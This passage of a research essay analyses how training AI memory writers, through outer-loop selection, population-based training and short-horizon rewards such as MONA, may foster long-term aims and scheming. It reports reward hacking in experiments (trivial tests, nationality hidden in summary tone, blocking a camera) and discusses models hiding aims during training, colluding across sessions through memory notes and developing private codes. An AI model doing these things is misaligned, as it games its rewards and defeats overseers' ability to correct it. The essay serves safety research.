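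While the agent is mostly cooperating, an occasional random defection earns +½ and raises the average reward for defecting. Once that average exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting. The first defection earns +½, but later ones mostly earn −½ because the agent's earlier defections now lower its reward. The average for defecting soon drops, and the agent goes back to cooperating.

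In the cooperative runs, the average rewards for cooperating and defecting both hovered around −0.07. Cooperating earns −1 after a defection and 0 otherwise, so about 7% of cooperative moves must have followed a defection. Defecting earns +½ after cooperation and −½ after a defection, so about 43% of defections must have followed cooperation. The agent must switch in each direction equally often, so it cooperated about 86% of the time.

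Similar cycles occur between separate learners. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), two Q-learners with no memory of past play played a prisoner's dilemma against each other and cooperated much of the time. Whenever they switched to defecting, their estimates of its value fell almost immediately and they returned to cooperating. This happened only when the benefit of joint cooperation was large.

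The correlation misleads the learner only because each average mixes good and bad inherited states. If the learner kept separate averages for steps after cooperation and steps after defection, defecting would have the higher average reward in both cases. A trainer of memory writers could avoid the problem by comparing each write with others made from the same store. Values like MemRL's aren't computed this way, which is why the memory-reward trap arises.

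There seems to be no published replication of these experiments, but Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested a related question with a language model in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks that stayed the same for about 30 episodes on average before changing. The model had its earlier attempts in context, so it could benefit from trying things out early. With the discount between episodes set to zero, it still explored at first and explored less later when choosing between three slot machines with unknown odds, and it lost little reward. The discount made more difference in a grid with hidden hazards. On a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for perfect play, the model scored 0.408 there with a discount of zero and 0.670 with a discount of 0.9.

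The correlation that affected the Q-learners can't explain this, because the training data came from random moves. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a model with little experience produces varied estimates, so its choices look random until it has more evidence. The model would then explore as a side effect of uncertainty, without receiving any credit for later episodes. A memory writer might likewise leave notes that help distant sessions without ever having been rewarded for it in training, so such notes are weak evidence about its planning horizon.

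### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the formula above, q now belongs to another learner, so cooperating lowers a learner's own score by ½ and helps a competitor. The outer loop therefore favours defection, just as REINFORCE does. If there are more copies than steps between selections, the next selection happens before any learner can return to a copy it has influenced.

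In both tests, this reduced undesired behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. It also stopped every Q-learner from settling on mostly cooperating. The exception was a population of 10 learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time, possibly because repeated copying soon fills a small population with near-identical learners, so a cooperator often inherits the environment from a copy of itself.

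The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, in which the recommender predicted which article a user would click on. There were ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article at the top made users of that type more interested in similar articles. Users who liked what they saw also came back more often than those who didn't. The audience therefore changed under any recommender, and the experiment measured whether an outer loop made it change more.

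With 20 learners and selection on accuracy every ten steps, accuracy rose faster than in ordinary training. But the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The extra change appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60%. At low accuracy, selection was associated with less change than ordinary training, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly capable before selection can favour changing the audience.

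Context swapping did not significantly affect the speed or extent of these changes. Without the outer loop, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverge. After a while, the best recommendations for one audience are wrong for another, and swapping keeps moving each learner to users whom other learners have shaped.

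### Outer loops in memory training

Carlsmith uses these results to argue that extra layers of selection can lengthen the incentivized episode, the period over which training pressures a model to optimize. He imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, a strategy video game, and train as they play. If the developer keeps the agent that does best in the final game, this creates some pressure to sacrifice earlier games for that one. Even trying several algorithms and keeping the one that works best is a kind of outer loop, which he calls "grad student descent".

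Carlsmith expects such outer loops to be weaker than gradient descent in many cases, and thinks the informal ones are usually weak enough to ignore when estimating the chance of scheming. A rough count supports him, since picking the best of 43 candidates provides at most 5.4 bits of selection, and he suggests that a single gradient update might be worth at least one bit. But the prisoner's dilemma result shows that an outer loop can still overcome gradient descent if it selects often enough from a large enough population. Population-based training also has an unusually direct influence because it copies the learners' parameters, whereas a search that only tunes learning rates can favour cooperation only indirectly.

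Memory systems already have several outer loops:

- Yan and colleagues keep only the best checkpoint from each stage of Memory-R2's curriculum.
- *MemEvolve* (2025) evolves the program that stores and retrieves memories. It scores each candidate on 60 tasks, starting with an empty store, and keeps the best one as the parent of three new versions. It repeats this for three rounds.
- Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026), in *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, have a language model write new memory programs based on the results of earlier ones. An agent first collects experience, and the program's score depends only on how well the agent does on later tasks. Their search produced 43 designs.

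In MemEvolve, a memory from the first task can help with any of the next 59, so the outer loop's horizon is far longer than one session. In Xiong and colleagues' method, success during the collection phase doesn't count. Both choices are deliberate, since the aim is to find memory systems that stay useful. The bit count also understates the second search, because the model proposing new designs can read the logs and work out what would help later.

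These loops mostly select programs rather than trained writers. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) come closer to the setup in the prisoner's dilemma in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained eight language models in parallel with reinforcement learning, and when one fell far enough behind on a validation set, the algorithm replaced its weights with those of a stronger one. This beat eight independent runs on all four benchmarks. They note that developers have seldom used the method for language models after pretraining. Their population was smaller than the smallest one Krueger and colleagues tried. The benchmark tasks are also separate, so a model can't give up reward on one task to improve the next, but it could if a memory store carried over between tasks.

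*Hyperagents* (2026) reports that an agent in a set evolved over many generations built a persistent memory, without being told to, and left notes in it for its successors. The agent recorded which earlier versions had scored best, why a recent change had gone too far, and plans for combining the strengths of two versions. Selection may have encouraged this, but a language model might also keep notes because people who run experiments do.

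### Selection and rotation with real memory stores

An outer loop can select for note B from the earlier example even when the developer uses the strict one-session rule, which favours note A. Suppose one version of the writer writes B every session, another writes A every session, and each keeps its own store. As before, the B-writer's task reward climbs to 6 per session while the A-writer's stays at 3. If the outer loop compares their latest task rewards, the B-writer leads from the fourth session, and after ten sessions the outer loop replaces the A-writer with a copy of the B-writer.

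Here selection corrects a mistake in the short-sighted rule, but it could equally favour a writer whose notes gradually steer the user towards easy tasks. A developer would create the same pressure by releasing several versions of an assistant and keeping the one with the best ratings after three months.

Context swapping would mean rotating writers among stores, so that each session starts with notes left by a different writer. The B-writer's notes would then help its competitors. Swapping is harder here than in the prisoner's dilemma, where the single entry lasts for one step. Note B earns reward for six sessions, so with four stores, its writer would return after four sessions, while the note was still useful. Seven stores would prevent this. For a preference that stays relevant for years, no practical number of stores would prevent it unless the trainer also cleared them.

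Rotation also requires separate writers. A company usually serves all its users with the same model, so moving the model from one store to another would only give it notes it had written elsewhere. The stores would also become less alike over time, as in the recommendation simulation. A writer that organises notes by project might inherit a store organised by date, along with a user who is used to a different assistant.

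A simpler approach is to prevent candidates from benefiting from their own past. The trainer could start every candidate from identical copies of the same stores, let it write during one session, score the next session's task, and then discard the results. Hy-Memory's training already uses identical starting stores, which removes the correlation between a writer's policy and what it inherits. Doing the same in the outer loop, and scoring only one later session, would also remove selection over longer periods. But the A-writer would then win again by 3 to 1, and the developer would lose a way to catch notes that help the next day but cause trouble for the rest of the week.

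## Whether short-horizon training produces a short-sighted model

A developer could reward each note only for the next session's task and start every candidate from identical memory stores. That would limit the planning horizon that training rewards to one session. The model might still look further ahead, because training acts on behavior, and two models can behave the same way for different reasons.

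*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. A memory writer might similarly learn to aim for a whole project's success even if its reward covered only the next day's session.

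### A button that pays now and costs later

The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a game in which pressing a button earns +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next, while not pressing it earns nothing. A model that maximizes only its current episode's reward presses the button. Pressing it every time yields −9 per episode after the first, so a model that maximizes its total reward over many episodes doesn't press it. The game has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used, where not pressing corresponds to cooperating.

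The essay's aim is to build models that press, taking reward now even though refraining would bring more later. The kind of deception feared in the essay requires the same patience as refraining, because the model hides its real aims during training in order to act on them afterwards. A model that never gives up reward now to get more later would seem to have no reason to deceive its trainers.

The essay distinguishes short-sighted training, where reward covers only the current episode, from short-sighted thinking, where the model gives no weight to anything later. Such training might produce short-sighted thinking but doesn't guarantee it, and according to the essay, nobody has yet defined short-sighted thinking precisely. Behaviour alone can't show whether a model thinks this way, because any sequence of actions is consistent with some short-sighted goal. For example, a model that doesn't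 press a button may care about the future, or it may have the short-sighted goal of not pressing buttons.

Training can also hide far-sighted thinking. Without the −10, both kinds of model would press. They behave differently only when one episode affects the next. Developers usually try to keep episodes separate, so a model could finish training without ever facing a choice that affects later episodes, then face such choices constantly once it has a memory store.

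### How hard training pushes against refraining

An ordinary policy-gradient update treats the previous choice as fixed, so it always makes pressing more likely, as in Krueger and colleagues' game. Without noise, GRPO would penalise giving up a tenth of a point as much as giving up a whole point.

The general argument against expecting short-horizon training to produce long-term aims is that training penalises the model whenever it gives up present reward for later gain. The argument is good, but it has two gaps. First, training compares attempts within a group, so it can correct this trade only when some attempts make it and others don't. A model that makes the trade 1% of the time would do so at least once in only 8% of groups of eight, and a model that never makes it is never corrected. Second, a far-sighted model that takes all the reward on offer during training gives nothing up, so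 it earns as much as a short-sighted one.

### Where a longer aim might come from

Short-horizon training might still produce longer-term goals because they can be simpler. If training tends to find simple goals, it might find "collect stamps" before "collect stamps until midnight", because the first has no time limit. Where the two goals conflict, training favours the second because pursuing the first loses reward. The model may also have some internal setting for how far ahead it looks, and training could lower it gradually if each reduction raised reward.

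*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers another reply. "Get reward in this episode" is also a single goal that applies everywhere. A model with a hidden long-term goal needs the extra reasoning that it should seek reward only while reward serves that goal. Training never uses the part about when to stop seeking reward, so that part might fade or never form. This makes simplicity a weak reason to expect long-term aims in particular, though the argument doesn't rule them out.

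A model trained on short-horizon rewards could also learn long-term planning by imitating people. Language models learn from human writing before they receive any reward, and people make plans that last for years. A model that imitates a company's founder may also imitate the founder's long-term planning. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers short-sighted imitation fairly promising for safety, since such a model would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier. Its actions could still serve long-term goals, because the people it imitates have such goals. Reward training would remove this habit only where it reduces reward. A writer might therefore keep leaving careful notes for next month because conscientious people do.

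The third argument is that copies of a model might cooperate. Suppose the model expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does. If both press, it gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If neither presses, it gets 0. Not pressing then looks better by 9 points, even to a model that cares only about the current episode.

But in training the predecessor's choice is already fixed, so a model that reasons its way to not pressing earns 1 point less than one that presses. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* gives this reply, and expects policy-gradient training to teach models to defect if they meet similar enough situations during training. The commenter would expect some collusion if selection acted on whole policies, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' population-based experiments.

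A related argument depends on the model being unsure which episode it is in. If pressing takes 10 points from every episode after the thousandth, a model that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being past that point has a selfish reason to refrain. The essay suggests looking for a deliberately limited way of making decisions that ignores all such arguments. It also notes that one obvious candidate has a weakness, because a model using it would often do better by rewriting itself to reason differently.

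A memory store makes cooperation between sessions easier than the essay assumes, because each session can read notes on what its predecessor did instead of having to guess. A session could write that it held back to give its successor an easier start, and ask the successor to do the same. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists persistent memory among the ways an ambitious goal could spread from one running copy of a model to others, and points out that the goal might only need to arise once. If the notes spread the goal after training has finished, no update penalises the sessions that act on it.

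Short-horizon training might sometimes favour a long-term aim. Suppose a writer has come to value a tidy memory store for its own sake. If it values only present tidiness, it deletes useful but messy notes, loses reward, and training corrects it. If it values tidiness over the long term, it might keep the messy notes during training to prevent its aim from being changed. An update from the first aim to the second would therefore increase reward. So would an update that replaced the tidiness aim with the intended one, and nobody knows which would be easier for training to find.

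### Does training on longer episodes make it likelier?

Carlsmith asks whether long episodes make a model more likely to acquire aims that extend beyond the episode. He imagines month-long episodes, in which training directly punishes the model for ignoring what happens a month after it acts.

The basic argument against a model developing aims that extend beyond the training episode is the same whether the episode lasts five minutes or a year. Training can't punish a model for neglecting what happens after the episode ends, but it does penalize a model for giving up reward during the episode for the sake of later outcomes, which a model with such aims could avoid only by behaving well strategically. Carlsmith still thinks that longer episodes make such aims at least somewhat more likely.

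His most concrete reason is that a model with month-long episodes gets used to reasoning about long-term consequences and becomes better at predicting them. If a scheming model needs a whole collection of such habits of thought, and not just a new goal to plug into an existing planner, long episodes supply more of them. He also suggests that long episodes might make the model think more about things beyond the episode, which could then become part of its goals, but he calls this especially speculative.

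He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a month is more likely to go on to care about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. He says it isn't clear how to justify this. Simplicity doesn't obviously help, since "five minutes" isn't meaningfully simpler than "a month".

Recent work on ability bears on his first reason. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that learn to reach nearby goals and then try distant ones. It proves that this training improves some policies at distant goals, and demonstrates the effect with certain algorithms in complex environments. Motwani and colleagues, however, assume in their analysis of long chains of problems that training below a given depth can't improve the skill specific to that depth. If the first result describes language models better, short episodes could teach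 a model the habits that worry Carlsmith. Neither work shows what a model would be motivated to do with the ability. Practising in a small maze can enable an agent to cross a large one without changing its motivations.

It also matters how long the model thinks its episode is. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one, so, like Carlsmith's incentivized episode, it doesn't have to match a single transcript. A model that thinks its entire deployment is one episode has much more time in which to benefit from taking control.

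Memory training makes this boundary unclear even under the strict rule. A write in session 1 shares reward with the work in session 2, and a write in session 2 with the work in session 3. Each link covers only two sessions, but the links overlap, so nothing in the model's training marks where one episode ends. A model could easily learn to treat all sessions that use the same store as one episode. This is a guess about how models generalise, and it would be worth testing.

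### Ngo's case against short-sighted training

In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that short-sighted training has major drawbacks and no clear safety benefit. He was writing about methods in which an overseer scores each action immediately by how useful it seems likely to be.

The drawback of scoring each action immediately is that the overseer has to predict its consequences. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train a champion Go player using only a program that recognises a won game, whereas immediate scoring requires someone to judge every move before the outcome is known. Similarly, when an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can give it no reward at first, wait for the response, and let the algorithm pass credit back, but a trainer who scores immediately has to decide straight away whether the email was good.

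As for benefits, Ngo showed that every set of immediate scores corresponds to some ordinary reward that favours the same behaviour. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the next situation. The matching reward is

R = M(s, a) − γ · (highest approval available in s′)

Suppose γ is 1 and an overseer gives note B from the earlier example an approval of 6 for its six useful sessions. In the next session the store has 5 points of value left, so the matching reward is 6 − 5 = 1, which is what B contributes in that session. For note A, the matching reward is 3 − 0 = 3. To predict approval, the writer has to estimate how useful each note will be over six sessions, just as it would with a six-session window, so short-horizon training doesn't necessarily produce a short-sighted model.

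Ngo also doubted that immediate scoring prevents manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, with propaganda for AI throughout. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest, and may be swayed by the predicted propaganda. If the predictions are too vague to sway the overseer, they are probably also too vague for the overseer to reward a plan that depends on details, such as making the right bolts for a rocket months ahead.

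Defenders of immediate scoring accepted the point about thinking, but argued that immediate scoring limits the damage a mistake can do. A small error in an ordinary reward can let a disastrous plan earn a high reward. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. An overseer who had to approve each turn of the wheel wouldn't have approved the circling. The defenders also replied that somebody has to predict consequences anyway when the results are decades away, and that AI assistance could keep the overseer ahead of the agent.

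They also suggested that an overseer could wait to see the full outcome before scoring each action. Ngo answered that this gives up the protection, because if an agent's first ten actions mislead the overseer about the result, the overseer will approve of all ten in hindsight. Later experiments support him on this point.

### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compared immediate scoring with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", updates each step using only that step's reward. Any foresight has to come from an overseer who judges how useful the step looks for the future. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where a model earns undeserved reward through several steps that wouldn't work separately.

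Both methods received the same rewards in each comparison. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning carried later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

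The second environment involved loan applications. The model summarised each application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a miss, the best possible average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored roughly 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored higher. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's didn't. The ordinary agent had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones, and to use that tone when deciding.

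The third, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole earns 1 point, but the episode ends as soon as the camera detects one going in. An agent can cheat by first blocking the camera with a box.

| Environment | Longest episode | Ordinary training taught the agent to | MONA taught the agent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, then code | 2 steps | Write a trivial test and code that passes it | Write varied tests and working code |
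| Loan applications | 2 steps | Hide nationality in the summary's tone | Decide without nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | 50 steps | Block the camera and push in both boxes | Push in one box |

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports exact figures for the grid from the original team's released data. With a neural-network policy, ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0% and 99.9%.

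These results answer part of Ngo's critique. His equivalence holds when the ordinary reward is built to match the overseer's approval. In practice, developers reward outcomes they can measure, and with rewards of that kind the two methods taught very different behaviour.

These experiments reveal less about what the models aimed at. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained the habit away in about as many steps as it needed to teach the task from scratch. This is direct evidence that short-horizon training can remove an existing multi-step strategy. But the agent was a small network in a grid, and blocking the camera reduced its approval at some step. A language model whose long-term aim never reduced its approval would face no such pressure. Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA removes only the incentive, and that a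 model with a developer-given "character" might still pursue hacks that its training never encouraged.

Redwood Research is more hopeful, based on argument rather than experiment, that the method could shape a model's aims. When one reward arrives at the end of an episode, a model that aims for reward over the whole episode behaves exactly like one that aims for credit only for its current action, so training can't favour either. Separate approval for each step can make the two behave differently, and training then favours the narrower aim. That aim should be safer, because a single action gives a model very little room to seize control.

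A direct test would be to train a writer on single sessions, then give it linked sessions with a choice like the button. Another design could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues, who give a model contrasting beliefs to measure whether it seeks reward. A researcher could lead one copy of a writer to believe that only the next session counts toward its reward, and another to believe that the next fifty do. If the two copies wrote different notes, that would be evidence that the writer was aiming at reward over whatever period it believed counted.

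### Between one step and the whole episode

In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues also tried horizons between the two extremes. The agent received full credit for a set number of steps, plus approval for what came after. The agent blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise they found a horizon that gave good performance without hacking.

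The longest safe horizon depended on how hard the hack was. In a version where the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe when it needed more boxes. Developers rarely know beforehand how hard a hack will be, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious guess at the safe horizon.

A longer horizon doesn't always make an agent behave worse or earn more reward. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91, because the path that looks better after two steps leads to a bad result at the third. An agent can also carry out a hack longer than its horizon by accident, if the first part earns reward on its own. For instance, a note that is legitimately useful tomorrow could also be the first step of a scheme that earns reward next month.

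Horizons of several steps allow a weak form of chaining, in which rewards beyond a write's horizon still affect it indirectly. Suppose each write gets credit for the next two sessions' tasks. The write in session 1 gets no credit for session 4. But session 4's results shape how the model learns to write in sessions 2 and 3, and what it writes in session 2 affects session 3's results, which count toward session 1's credit. Farquhar and colleagues describe this coupling as hard to predict but probably more benign than ordinary long-horizon training.

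### What the protection costs

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary training. If the overseer's approval were perfect, MONA could in theory find the best policy, and if approval is based on how well an expert would expect to do from there, MONA does at least as well as copying the expert. But MONA can't easily teach a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, whose reward hacking they considered detectable and fixable.

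Heath replaced the grid's ideal overseer with simple classifiers trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of these runs had no hacking, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The result mainly shows that a mediocre overseer may teach very little in a short run.

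### Approving a note when the model writes it

MONA's experiments didn't involve memory stores, so applying their results to memory writes is an inference. The closest equivalent would be an overseer like the grader in the earlier example, who rewards each note for its predicted usefulness as soon as it is written. The span between write and reward would be zero, but an overseer with good foresight would still reject the note about skipping tests, which the strict one-session rule rewards.

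The strict rule looks riskier than its short horizon suggests, because it scores a note by what happens when the next session reads it. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar with the loan applications, scoring each summary by passing it to a frozen model and checking that model's decision. The hidden signal of nationality returned, even though the algorithm still updated each step separately. A short horizon therefore doesn't stop a writer from learning to write notes that influence their reader in ways the developer wouldn't approve of.

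When the same model learned both steps, it first found a tone that swayed an untrained reader. It later found a better code, which worked best when the model did the reading itself. A writer that reads its own notes in the next session could develop a private code in the same way.

The overseer's criterion matters as much as the timing of the judgment. An overseer who predicts only the next session's score would approve of the earlier note recommending small requests, because it makes the next task easier, but one who asks whether the note helps with the work the user actually wants would not. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about prediction markets, whose traders might correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack.

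Using approval to reward notes would also have weaknesses. A writer could learn to make notes sound more useful than they are, since MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. It might also stop writing terse notes that work well but look like nonsense to the overseer. If the developer keeps retraining the overseer on how this writer's notes turned out, the results of later sessions would again influence the writer's training through the overseer's updated judgement.

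It is also unclear whether the writer would learn to please the overseer today or to be useful over the next fifty sessions, since an accurate overseer would reward both equally. Carlsmith warns about this kind of training partly because it directs the model's attention to distant results, with no limit set by the episode's length. He adds that an overseer's forecast is probably noisier than a reward based on real results. An overseer might foresee that a plan will make a company succeed in three years but not that it will also harm other people, and so reward a harmful long-term aim as readily as a good one. Scoring notes on arrival gives the writer the shortest possible planning horizon, but it may be more likely than the strict rule to produce a writer that cares about the distant future.
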